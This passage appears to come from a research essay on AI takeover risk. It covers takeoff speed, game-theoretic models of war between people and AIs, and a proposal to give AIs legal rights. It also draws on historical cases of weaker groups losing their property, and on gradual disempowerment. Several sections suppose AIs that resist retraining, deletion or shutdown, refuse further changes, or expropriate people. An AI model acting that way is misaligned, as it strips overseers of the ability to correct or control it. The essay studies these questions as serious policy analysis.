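Measurements from other fields don't settle which row applies. Assadi reports that *r* is usually below 1 where researchers can measure it well, as with soybean yields, but that estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. For software, he most trusts a study of the chess program Stockfish, because it had a continuous record of changes to the code. That study also gave the lowest software estimate.

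Evidence from later in 2026 makes a slow takeoff somewhat less likely. In the interview, Filan said that Anthropic's Claude was not very good at tasks that required staying coherent for a couple of hours. By November, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a week, and the length of the tasks they could finish was reportedly growing tenfold a year. We can't infer *r* from these measurements, because developers were also adding chips and data. The measurements also mostly cover tasks whose results are easy to check, and research that calls for judgement still seems to need people. The evidence is a reason to put the chance of a runaway process above Assadi's 5–10%, but it doesn't support a precise figure.

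Faster AIs would also have more opportunities to turn on people in any given year. Hanson wrote a book about emulated human minds that run on computers and live through millennia in one human year. In an exchange with Hanson published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan calculated that if each generation of these minds had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating people, the chance over a human year, or roughly 100 generations, would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his book covered.

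Filan also worried that if each of many AIs has the same 0.5% chance of starting to rob people, one of them probably will, and the others will then have less reason to hold back. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one starts is about 39% with 100 AIs and over 99% with 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police each other to protect the system. They would have a selfish reason to do so only if they owned property under it, and in late 2026 no AI legally owns anything.

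## Would legal rights for AIs make peace more likely?

An AI that owns nothing has no property to lose by fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law therefore pushes people and capable AIs towards war. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from fighting.

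The argument applies to AIs that have at least partly different goals from their owners, can anticipate what others will do, and might either win or lose a war against people.

### The law as it stands

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property and has no rights or duties. The developer may copy, alter or delete it, and take whatever it earns. Anyone who makes a deal with the AI can break the deal without penalty. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Filan, Salib gives the example of an AI with its own digital wallet. If the head of the developer empties the wallet, he breaks no law, because the coins never belonged to the AI. The law does give property and contract rights to some nonhumans, such as corporations, which can own factories and sue customers who don't pay.

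If an AI shares only 40% of its owner's goals, the company that owns it has good reason to retrain it or switch it off, because a replacement that shares 80% would be worth much more. Either would be a disaster for the AI. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone shares the risk that the AI fights back.

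### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein treat people and AIs as two players who choose at the same time. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good. For people, switching off or retraining the AIs counts as an attack.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

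If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers in the table are invented, and only their order matters. That order reflects the assumptions that a winner gains resources, that striking is better than being struck, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, including one in which each side would willingly keep the peace if it expected the other to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table therefore explains how a war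 could start between rational parties, but it is no evidence that one is likely.

Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't change their choice, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to fear from a court.

### A right not to be harmed

The law could instead forbid companies to delete or retrain an AI, while still letting them decide what work it does. Suppose that under this law, AIs that obey get 1,500 and people get 3,500. People would exploit the AIs, because leaving them alone would get people only 3,000. The AIs would obey rather than go to war, because war would get them only 1,000.

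But this peace is fragile. It holds only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and people get more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. Here they have 5,000, the amount people would get from a one-sided attack. If people would get only 3,999 from such an attack, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no split of that amount would keep both sides from attacking.

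AIs would also have little reason to trust such a law. Everything it gave them would be something people could otherwise take, so the more generous it was, the more people would gain by repealing it. If AIs were growing stronger, people might prefer to attack while they could still win. It could also be dangerous for people to stop exploiting the AIs and leave them alone, because the AIs' payoff would then be 3,000 for keeping the peace and 5,000 for attacking.

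### From one war to many trades

Ordinary trade can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they do. If one of them cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so neither wants to go first. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, and both do better by keeping their word.

People and AIs couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to hear the loser's case. They could make small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and if either side cheated, the other could still go to court. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue for harm so that nobody could demand better terms by threatening to smash its computers.

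The two sides can fight only once but can trade every day. If each side earns 3 per trade, it will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, people 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by attacking if the other attacks, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to trade. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, an AI should choose it only if it is at least 99.9% sure that people will do the same, but if trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would also help by showing AIs that people mean to trade.

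They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the general idea that trade promotes peace, but Hindu and Muslim merchants continued to have things to sell each other, and people might eventually have nothing to sell to AIs.

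### How much trade is enough

Salib and Goldstein reach their total of 1,667 trades by counting a benefit in the distant future as equal to one today. They say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed. But it could mean that no number of trades is enough. If a benefit in the next round is worth γ times as much as one today, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, that means valuing a benefit a year from now at about 80% or more of its value today, which seems quite possible, but with one trade a year the figure rises to 99.94%, which takes extraordinary patience.

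More generally, a side prefers peace if

*s*/(1 − γ) > *G*

where *s* is its gain from each round of trade and *G* is its net gain from war, meaning what it could expect to have after a war minus what it would own without one. The condition has to hold for both sides.

Suppose AIs own 30 of 100 units and people own the other 70. Suppose also, as in one of Salib and Goldstein's illustrations, that a war would destroy 20 units and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40 units from a war, so people would lose 30 by fighting and the AIs would gain 10. If the discount factor γ is 0.95 a year, a steady yearly gain from trade is worth 20 times a single year's gain.

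| AIs' yearly gain from trade | Value of all future trade | Gain from war | Better for the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 | trade |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | trade |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | no difference |
| 0.25 | 5 | 10 | war |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | war |

As human work loses value, lower rows of the table apply to the AIs. Stronger AIs also need to gain more from trade to stay peaceful. With a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72 units from a war, a gain of 42, so trade would have to bring them more than 2.1 units a year to keep them peaceful.

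Peace on these terms could still leave people poor, because whether AIs keep the peace depends on what they gain from trade, not on what people earn. The less an AI pays for human work, the more it gains from each trade and the more reason it has to keep the peace. Salib agreed with Filan's suggestion that wages might be too low to live on.

The argument is also weaker for people who live on rent than for people who work. An AI that rents a field from a family would gain more by seizing it and paying no rent. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might buy resources from people for a while, but they think only human work could keep the peace once those resources were sold. If they are right, people who can no longer work would have to depend on something else, such as the fear of being next that Assadi describes.

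### When the end of trade is in sight

Suppose the AIs' gain from trade starts at 1 unit a year and falls by 10% each year. In the example with even odds, the AIs lose 5% of 10 units, or 0.5 units, by waiting a year to fight. They would therefore keep trading until a year's trade was worth less than 0.5 units, which happens after seven years.

But people can make the same calculation. If striking first improves the odds, people would want to strike in year six, the AIs in year five, and so on back to the present. When Filan raised this problem, Salib agreed that if both sides could foresee a war in the near future, it would start now. He said people should be "medium worried" about this.

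He also pointed out that countries rarely behave this way. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but it prefers to buy Guatemalan coffee. The example is only partly reassuring, because humans might run out of things to sell to AIs, and nobody expects that to happen to Guatemala.

Salib's main reply is that a war in the distant future has little effect on present choices, especially if nobody knows whether it will come. He told Filan it was important that the end of human usefulness not be obvious. Filan asked whether people should then avoid looking into the question, or at least keep the answer from the AIs. Salib thought it was probably better to know, because people could then use the law to improve the outcome. For example, they might grant rights only to AIs that agreed to limit how fast they improved themselves, which could keep human work useful for longer.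 Keeping the AIs uncertain would be much harder, because AIs that forecast better than economists would probably work out the answer first.

### Rights for a hostile AI

An AI that can earn money can also buy weapons, influence and computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to an AI that people can easily control, and no difference to one that could defeat people with almost no risk to itself. They argue that rights matter for AIs between these extremes. In their model, such an AI would attack soon if it had no rights, so at worst, granting it rights would delay the war.

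They concede that delaying a war could be deadly, because an AI that people might have beaten could use its earnings to become unbeatable and then attack. Suppose that without rights there is a 40% chance of war, and people would win half the time. Their chance of losing everything is then 20%. If rights cut the chance of war to 15% but people would always lose, the danger falls to 15%. But if the chance of war without rights were only 20%, the same rights would raise the danger from 10% to 15%. The case for rights is therefore weak unless war is quite likely without them.

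To limit this risk, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy or improve themselves freely. They suggest banning AIs from buying weapons or political influence and requiring them to report how they use computing power. AIs with property could pay fines, so courts would have a penalty milder than deletion. Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how much power the AI gained, because an AI might do no harm until it was too strong to punish. But fines work only while people can still collect them. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, because losing the chips would hurt AIs more than people.

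None of these rules would stop AIs from getting rich. In the earlier example with 30% returns, AIs saved more than people did and owned 97% of all wealth after 50 years. At that point, a war that destroyed 20 out of 100 units of wealth would leave them worse off even if they were certain to win, because they would go from 97 units to 80. But if the war destroyed only one unit, certain victory would leave them with 99, a gain of two.

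### Who would pay to build them

A company that couldn't keep what its AI earned would have little reason to build it. Filan compared the proposal to others that sound friendly to AI but would halt its development. Salib agreed that if a law simply granted AIs these rights, companies might stop building such AIs or move abroad.

He suggested that an AI could instead owe its maker 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had made a hundred times their money. If they had put in $10 billion, they would be owed $1 trillion, and at 15% the AI would have to take in about $6.7 trillion to pay it off. It might fail to do so if newer models took its customers. Salib thought the first such AI might ask for protection from constant competition with better models.

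Assadi hopes that such rights would lead companies to build AIs that want to repay them. But a company that could do this reliably could probably also build an AI that reliably wants to obey the law, and then people wouldn't need the rights to keep the peace. Companies already profit from AIs that share their goals, and they keep all of that profit instead of 15%. Assadi's argument is stronger for an AI that works only because it has no choice. Its owner can make money from it now, but would get little from it if it were free to leave.

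Salib told Filan that he and Goldstein were working on a paper arguing that these rights would help people even if AIs shared human goals perfectly. Part of the argument is that an AI wanting only to help people would still have to decide whether a tonne of copper should go into hospitals or power lines, and market prices would help it choose. This is a good argument for letting AIs buy and sell, but a weaker one for letting them keep the proceeds, since an AI can also trade at market prices on its owner's behalf.

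### What counts as one AI

Contracts and fines work only if a court can tell who made the deal. An AI might borrow money, pass it to a copy of itself and shut down, leaving the lender unsure whom to sue. Salib told Filan that he and Goldstein were considering whether company law could help, since it already gives a single legal identity to a collection of people and assets.

Salib and Goldstein model all AIs as one player. They defend this on the grounds that millions of copies with the same goals might act as one, and that the first AI of this kind might leave little demand for others. If so, only the gains from trade would protect people, because Assadi's argument requires AIs that have different aims and distrust each other.

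It is also unclear when an AI would acquire its rights. Developers train a model through many small changes, and at some point it might become capable enough to qualify. Filan asked whether it could then refuse further changes, since they might alter its goals. Salib said he had not thought much about this. Filan suggested that an AI might have a right not to be altered but no right to stop its maker from building a slightly different version. If a company retrains or deletes every AI that fails a safety test, AIs still have the same reason to resist as they do under current law. Salib thought the test result could instead determine which rules an AI had to follow.

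Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AIs were dangerous, provided the AIs could use them sensibly. Some can't yet, and Salib and Goldstein give the example of a customer who talked a shop's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Granting rights this early would be expensive, because companies would have to share the earnings of AIs they could still safely control. Salib and Goldstein see this cost as useful, since AIs would have more reason to believe a promise that people were already paying to keep. But it would also give companies a strong reason to oppose the law.

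## When do arrangements between unequal powers last?

People hold most of the power today, so a law giving AIs rights would be a promise by the stronger side to the weaker. In an economy run by AIs, who might by then hold most of the power, human property would depend on their promise to respect it. Political scientists have studied why promises by the stronger side fail, and history has many examples of weaker groups that relied on them.

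### The promise a rising power cannot make

War destroys things, so there is always some peaceful split that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why countries sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers is that shifting power creates a commitment problem. The rising side would like to promise to keep to today's terms, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court can hold it to its promise.

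Suppose people and AIs share an economy that yields 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy 20% of that yearly output and give the winner the rest. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war fought this year, but only a 10% chance of winning one fought next year or later.

If people fight now, they can expect 64 units a year, which is 80% of the remaining 80. If people wait, the AIs will be able to expect 72 units a year from a war, so they will accept no less than that in peace. That leaves people at most 28. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, fighting is worth 1,280 units in total to people, while waiting is worth only 632, even if the AIs let people have all 100 units this year.

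A permanent split of 70 for people and 30 for AIs would be better for both than a war this year, which would give them an expected 64 and 16. But next year the AIs could get 72 by fighting, so they would drop the deal, and people know it. People therefore attack this year, although neither side hates the other or misjudges its strength. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

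Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one step than the two sides save by avoiding war. If both are very patient and war destroys a share *d* of everything, they fight when the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ and

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

| Share that war would destroy | Sudden increase in the chance of winning that leads to war |
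|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |
| 50% | none is large enough |

Slower change makes peace easier to keep. In the example, the AIs' chance of winning jumps from 20% to 90% in a year. If it rose evenly over 14 years or more, the AIs could keep the peace by leaving people nearly everything in the meantime, and people would never do better by fighting. This benefit of a slow takeoff doesn't depend on how well courts adapt.

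Concessions can also shift power. If AIs ask for chips or power stations, each one that people hand over makes the next demand harder to refuse. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the weaker side keeps giving way without a war, because each demand leaves it as well off as fighting would. Through a series of small concessions, it can lose most of what it had. War breaks out only if a single concession changes the odds abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might.

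Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. He thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but probably didn't cause the war by itself, so the mechanism is better established in theory than as an explanation of particular wars.

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects such shifts to be unusually large with AI, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AIs may improve themselves. He also thinks a war would be hard to limit. Human armies can agree to spare cities or stop at a river because both sides have cities and territory, but AIs may have neither. He suggests capping increases in AI capabilities and perhaps giving AIs territory of their own. His analysis leaves out AIs vastly stronger than people, which would have little to fear from a war.

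The model assumes that humanity decides as one whether to fight, which is its least realistic part when applied to AI. Companies and governments that profit from AI would have little desire to attack it, and most people might not notice the shift until it was over. People would then get the 28 units without having had the choice of 64.

### Peace on worse terms

Such a peace could leave people poorer than they were before AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. If the stronger side can inflict losses on the weaker one, the weaker side may be guaranteed less than it had before they met.

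In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. If the AI doesn't care about people but would lose half its output without them, it would give up to half the resources to keep them working, which is more than the tenth they need. If it would lose only 5% of its output, it would give them at most 5%, and they would be worse off than before AI. If it didn't need them at all, it would leave them a tenth only if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce.

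Assadi told Filan that insurgencies show how much damage a weak group can do even when it loses. But Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AIs produce. If so, people would eventually have to rely on AIs that care about them.

A country with far better AI than its neighbours would have similar trouble convincing them that it would show restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that such a country could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. But training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour, and other countries don't yet have the means they would need to check the systems.

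### Treaties and conquests

Assadi and his critics both use historical cases to support their views on property owned by humans. The cases differ in what the weaker group could offer and in who could enforce its claims.

| Weaker group | What it could offer | Shared legal system | Who could enforce its claims | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokees | Military help, then mostly land | Partly | The federal government, which didn't | Their homeland |
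| Aboriginal Tasmanians | An end to fighting | In name | The colonial government | Nearly all their land and most of their lives |
| Indian princes | Soldiers, taxes and local government | Treaties with Britain | Britain, which feared revolt | Independence, then their thrones |
| Peoples of the Aztec empire | Labour, tribute and allies | After the conquest | The Spanish Crown | Self-rule, wealth and most of the population |
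| British aristocrats | Land, capital and political support | Yes | Courts and a Parliament they sat in | Political power and much of their land |
| French nobles | Land and public service | Yes | A state that changed the law | Feudal income and some land |
| Amish | Food, furniture and building work | Yes | Courts and Congress | Some access to farmland |

The Cherokees of the American Southeast had treaties with the United States from 1785. They were useful allies, and in 1814 they fought beside Andrew Jackson against a faction of the Creek people. After the war with Britain ended in 1815, the United States needed such allies less, while white settlers wanted more land for cotton. Guive Assadi describes what followed as Jackson's break with Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging Native Americans to farm so that they would need less land and could sell the rest without harm.

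This account is too favorable to Jefferson. In 1802 his administration promised Georgia that it would obtain the Native American land there as soon as it could do so peacefully. A year later he wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt, because they would then sell land. He added that Native Americans would in time have to become citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. The Cherokees did take up settled farming, but success made them less willing to sell, and after 1819 they refused to give up more land. In 1827 they adopted a written constitution.

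The Cherokee also won in court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the state ignored the ruling and Jackson, by then president, did not stop it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up the homeland for $5 million and land in the West. The Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 the army forced out most of those who had stayed, and the usual estimate is that about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. The 1835 treaty had promised that no state would ever include the new land without Cherokee consent, but the land became part of Oklahoma in 1907.

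A theft can be worthwhile for those who decide on it even when their society as a whole loses. Assadi argues that Indian removal was also bad for other Americans, because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers and made later wars worse. A war with the Seminoles, who refused to leave Florida, cost tens of millions of dollars, but taxpayers across the country paid for it, while settlers in Georgia got the farms. Powell shows in a related model that a faction in power may choose a war that leaves its country poorer if winning helps the faction stay in office.

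Tasmania is Assadi's best example of a total seizure that was rational for those who carried it out. He is wrong, however, to compare the Tasmanians to people of half a million years ago and to say that they had no authorities to negotiate with. The Tasmanians were modern humans whose ancestors had arrived roughly 40,000 years earlier. They resisted so effectively that in 1830 Governor George Arthur sent over 2,000 men across the island to drive them out of the settled districts, in an operation that captured two people.

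Negotiation worked better. George Augustus Robinson, Arthur's envoy, persuaded one group after another to stop fighting, apparently by telling some that they could stay in their own country. The colony instead sent about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Several thousand people had lived in Tasmania when the British settled in 1803, and only 47 were left at the Flinders Island settlement when it closed in 1847. Arthur later regretted that Britain had not made a treaty at the beginning. Thousands of their descendants live in Australia today, although Assadi implies that the Tasmanians died out entirely.

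The colonists wanted grassland for sheep and had convicts to do the work, so they had little use for Tasmanian labour. Alston and Mueller (2022), in *Property Rights in Historical Political Economy*, describe a milder version of the same process among settlers in the American West, Australia and Brazil. The first settlers held land by their own force, and newcomers left it alone. As the newcomers gained political influence, the state, which was stronger than the first settlers, began to enforce the newcomers' titles instead. So an owner's position can collapse when the enforcer changes sides, even if the owner is as strong as before.

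Britain had more use for India's princes, who supplied soldiers and money and governed large areas cheaply. But it annexed several states between 1848 and 1856, including Jhansi and Awadh, often because a ruler had no natural heir. After the revolt of 1857, Queen Victoria promised to honour the treaties and take no more territory, and Britain largely kept that promise for 90 years. At independence in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the land.

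Assadi says that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Britain declared that its treaties with the princely states ended with its rule, and India absorbed the states within about two years, taking Hyderabad by force in 1948. In return for giving up power, the princes kept private property and received pensions guaranteed by the constitution of 1950. That guarantee lasted 21 years. By 1971 the princes had no armies and little else that the government needed, and India amended the constitution to abolish the pensions.

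Native allies and smallpox helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs, as did the better weapons that the critics emphasize. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with several hundred soldiers. When the capital fell in 1521, tens of thousands of native allies were fighting alongside him, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and smallpox had killed a large part of the city's defenders. For three centuries the Tlaxcalans kept their own council and some exemptions from tribute, though Spanish officials gradually weakened these.

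Assadi is right that the Spanish conquerors did not take everything. They wanted labour and tribute, so they left villages in place, and Spanish courts heard many native claims to land. Cortés gave the town of Tacuba to Isabel, the emperor Moctezuma's daughter, who married Spaniards. Mexico was still paying a pension to Moctezuma's descendants in the 1930s. But being needed did not make ordinary people safe. The conquerors forced them to work, and within a century the population of central Mexico had fallen by perhaps 80% or more, mainly through disease.

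### Losing power without losing a war

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on wages below subsistence, compares people with Europe's aristocrats. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), he argues that the Industrial Revolution took away aristocrats' influence but did not necessarily make any of them worse off, because the economy grew. He argues that people could likewise live well beside AIs that had most of the power.

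Some British aristocrats stayed rich as their class lost political power. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain, and families with land in London are still enormously rich. Many others lost much of their wealth. Cheap American grain cut farm rents, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. By 1919 the tax on the largest estates at death was 40%, and landowners were selling farms in large numbers. The decline was slow and mostly peaceful, partly because aristocrats sat in Parliament throughout and helped to set its terms.

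Alston and Mueller summarise a theory of why European elites gave ordinary people the vote. An elite threatened with revolution could offer money or land, but could take these back once the danger had passed. A vote was a more credible offer because it gave people a say in later decisions. The same reasoning suggests that people would be safer with a lasting share of political power than with a promise of income.

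France's nobles lost their say much faster. In August 1789 the National Assembly abolished their feudal privileges, and in 1793 the revolutionary government cancelled the remaining feudal dues without compensation. These dues were payments that peasants owed to a lord, and to him they were property that produced an income without work. The state also seized and sold the land of nobles who fled abroad. Yet most nobles stayed in France and survived. By a common estimate, their share of the land fell only from about a quarter to a fifth, and in 1825 the restored monarchy granted compensation for the confiscated land. The feudal dues never came back. Sharing a legal system with everyone else didn't protect the nobles once other people controlled it.

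The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, have done far better. Their North American population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 today. They have little political power, but tolerating them requires almost nothing of other Americans. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. The seizure caused a public outcry, and four years later Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the tax.

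The Amish too have been outbid for land. Around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, farms have become so expensive that many Amish men now build houses, make furniture or run small businesses. They can do this because their neighbours buy what they make, but people outbid by AIs might have no such customers.

### How far the cases apply

The seven cases suggest that the weaker side did worst when the stronger side wanted its land and had no use for its people, though these are famous cases and not a fair sample. AIs that needed space and energy but no human labour would be in a similar position to the sheep farmers in Tasmania. Courts and treaties helped only while someone with power wanted to enforce them. Britain, for example, honoured its treaties with the Indian princes after a revolt had shown the danger of breaking them.

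The groups in these cases were also much more alike than people and AIs are. They could marry and have children together, so some members of the losing side became relatives and heirs of the winners. John Ross, the elected leader who fought Cherokee removal, had mostly Scottish ancestors. Missionaries and nearly a third of the Senate opposed the removal treaty, partly out of sympathy for people like themselves. Barnett argued in the same discussion that any one person is helpless against everyone else combined, yet the law protects them. A commenter, Ian Turner, asked in reply whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat. The people who make and enforce human law also need its protection, whereas AIs might not need the laws that protect people.

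People are building the AIs, which gives them an advantage over the Cherokee and Tasmanians, who had no part in shaping the settlers' character. If developers make AIs that care about human welfare, those AIs could treat people much better than colonists treated the people whose land they wanted, but if the developers fail, an AI could lack even the sympathy that a few colonists felt.

### How long would it have to last?

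A child born into an economy run by AIs would need their property to stay safe for 80 years or more. Even a small yearly risk adds up over that time. If an arrangement has a 1% chance of collapse each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 25 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 88% | 61% |
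| 1% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 60% | 13% |
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% |

Faster growth could make arrangements more likely to fail in any given year. Arrangements often fail because something changes, as when cotton made Cherokee land more valuable, and a faster-growing economy changes more each year. Suppose an arrangement has a 1% chance of failing each year when the economy grows by 3% a year, and that this risk depends on how much the economy grows rather than on how much time passes. At 30% growth, the economy would expand as much in 11 years as it would in a century at 3%, so the arrangement would have only a 37% chance of lasting 11 years.

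But the risk could fall over time as people and AIs get used to an arrangement and come to depend on it in more ways. If the risk began at 5% a year and halved every decade, the arrangement would have a 47% chance of lasting a century. If it lasted that long, it would almost certainly last another century.

If power keeps shifting towards AIs, the risk of the arrangement ending is more likely to rise. If that risk began at 0.1% a year and doubled every decade, the arrangement would have a 65% chance of lasting 50 years but almost no chance of lasting 100. Owners who had received every dividend for the first 50 years would have good reason to feel safe, even though the risk would have reached about 3% a year and would still be rising.

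## Would states still protect people whose work they do not need?

The Cherokees lost their land even though they had won in the Supreme Court, because the president would not enforce the ruling. Most people in rich countries can expect their government to uphold their property rights and pay their pensions. Governments do this partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI could take over all of these roles.

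### What rulers gain by protecting people

In the 1990s the economist Mancur Olson explained why even a selfish ruler might protect his subjects. A bandit who raids a village once takes everything he can carry. What Olson called a stationary bandit, who settles there and takes a share of every harvest, gets more if the villagers keep their seed and feel safe enough to plant it.

Suppose such a ruler takes a third of all income. If schooling costs him $10,000 per child and adds $60,000 to the child's lifetime earnings, he gets back $20,000, so he pays for it. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only $6,000, he gets back $2,000 and closes the school.

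Olson's reasoning also applies to property. A ruler who lives on taxes from AI companies has good reason to protect their factories and contracts, but much less reason to care who owns their shares. If he took a retired teacher's shares and gave them to his own brother, the companies would pay him the same tax. He would hold back only if the theft frightened investors whose money he needed. Assadi makes the same argument about AIs.

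People can also revolt. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Europe's elites shared power because they feared revolution. In their theory, an elite compares what it would lose by sharing power with what it expects to lose by refusing. Suppose an elite owns 100 units of wealth, a successful revolt would take all of it, and sharing power would take 15 units. If a revolt has a 30% chance of succeeding, the elite expects to lose 30 units by refusing, so it shares power. If AI surveillance cuts that chance to 5%, the elite expects to lose only 5 units, so it keeps its power.

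But a much richer elite could more easily afford to prevent a revolt. If 2 units would keep everyone comfortable, paying them would be worthwhile even if the risk of revolt were only 5%. So a weak threat of revolt might still protect people's incomes after it had stopped protecting their vote. Strikes would lose their force sooner, because employers lose nothing when people whose work they don't need stop working.

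### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence step by step, without any AI seizing power. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems run on human work. The second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has run on human work. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have had to make things that people want.

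Governments depend on people in several ways, and AI could weaken each of them.

| What people provide | How it protects them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on their work | The government gains when they are healthy and skilled | Most revenue comes from AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Machines do the watching and fighting |
| Officials and judges | They use discretion when they apply a rule | AI drafts and interprets the law |
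| Willing obedience | Governments can't force everyone all the time | Surveillance makes force cheaper |

People could lose their influence over the state without anyone intending it. A ministry replaces clerks because software is cheaper, and an army buys drones because its rivals have them. Institutions that refuse to automate fall behind. People might end up rich but without much say, or they might be unable to afford food because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

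Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread among the economy, government and public opinion, even though government might correct the economy and public opinion might correct the government. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape law and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with far more money. AIs could also change public opinion by continuing to spread ideologies that ruin their human followers and would once have died out with them.

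If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone $30,000 a year, people can eat, but they may have less power over the government. A citizen who protests risks losing her payments, and the government loses no revenue if she stops cooperating, because it no longer depends on her taxes.

People's property would also be at risk. Governments have seized property and cancelled rights within a few years even when they needed people. In the past, a government that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI could let such a government survive. Law could also become so complicated that owners need an AI to tell them what they own.

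The paper explains how these effects might work but doesn't estimate how strong they are. Its argument from dependence also has exceptions, since rulers often needed slaves, serfs and conquered peoples but treated them terribly. A ruler who needs people's work has a reason to keep them working, but not necessarily to respect their property. The protection that people in democracies have today also comes from their votes, their organisations and the sympathy of other citizens.

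### Two darker versions

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and have a lot of poverty. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so a far-sighted ruler has reason to educate people for other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run ministries and armies. Parents may still want human teachers, but this won't save many teaching jobs if governments have no reason to fund schools and parents have no income to pay fees.

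Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies provided similar shares, governments would depend much less on their people's work.

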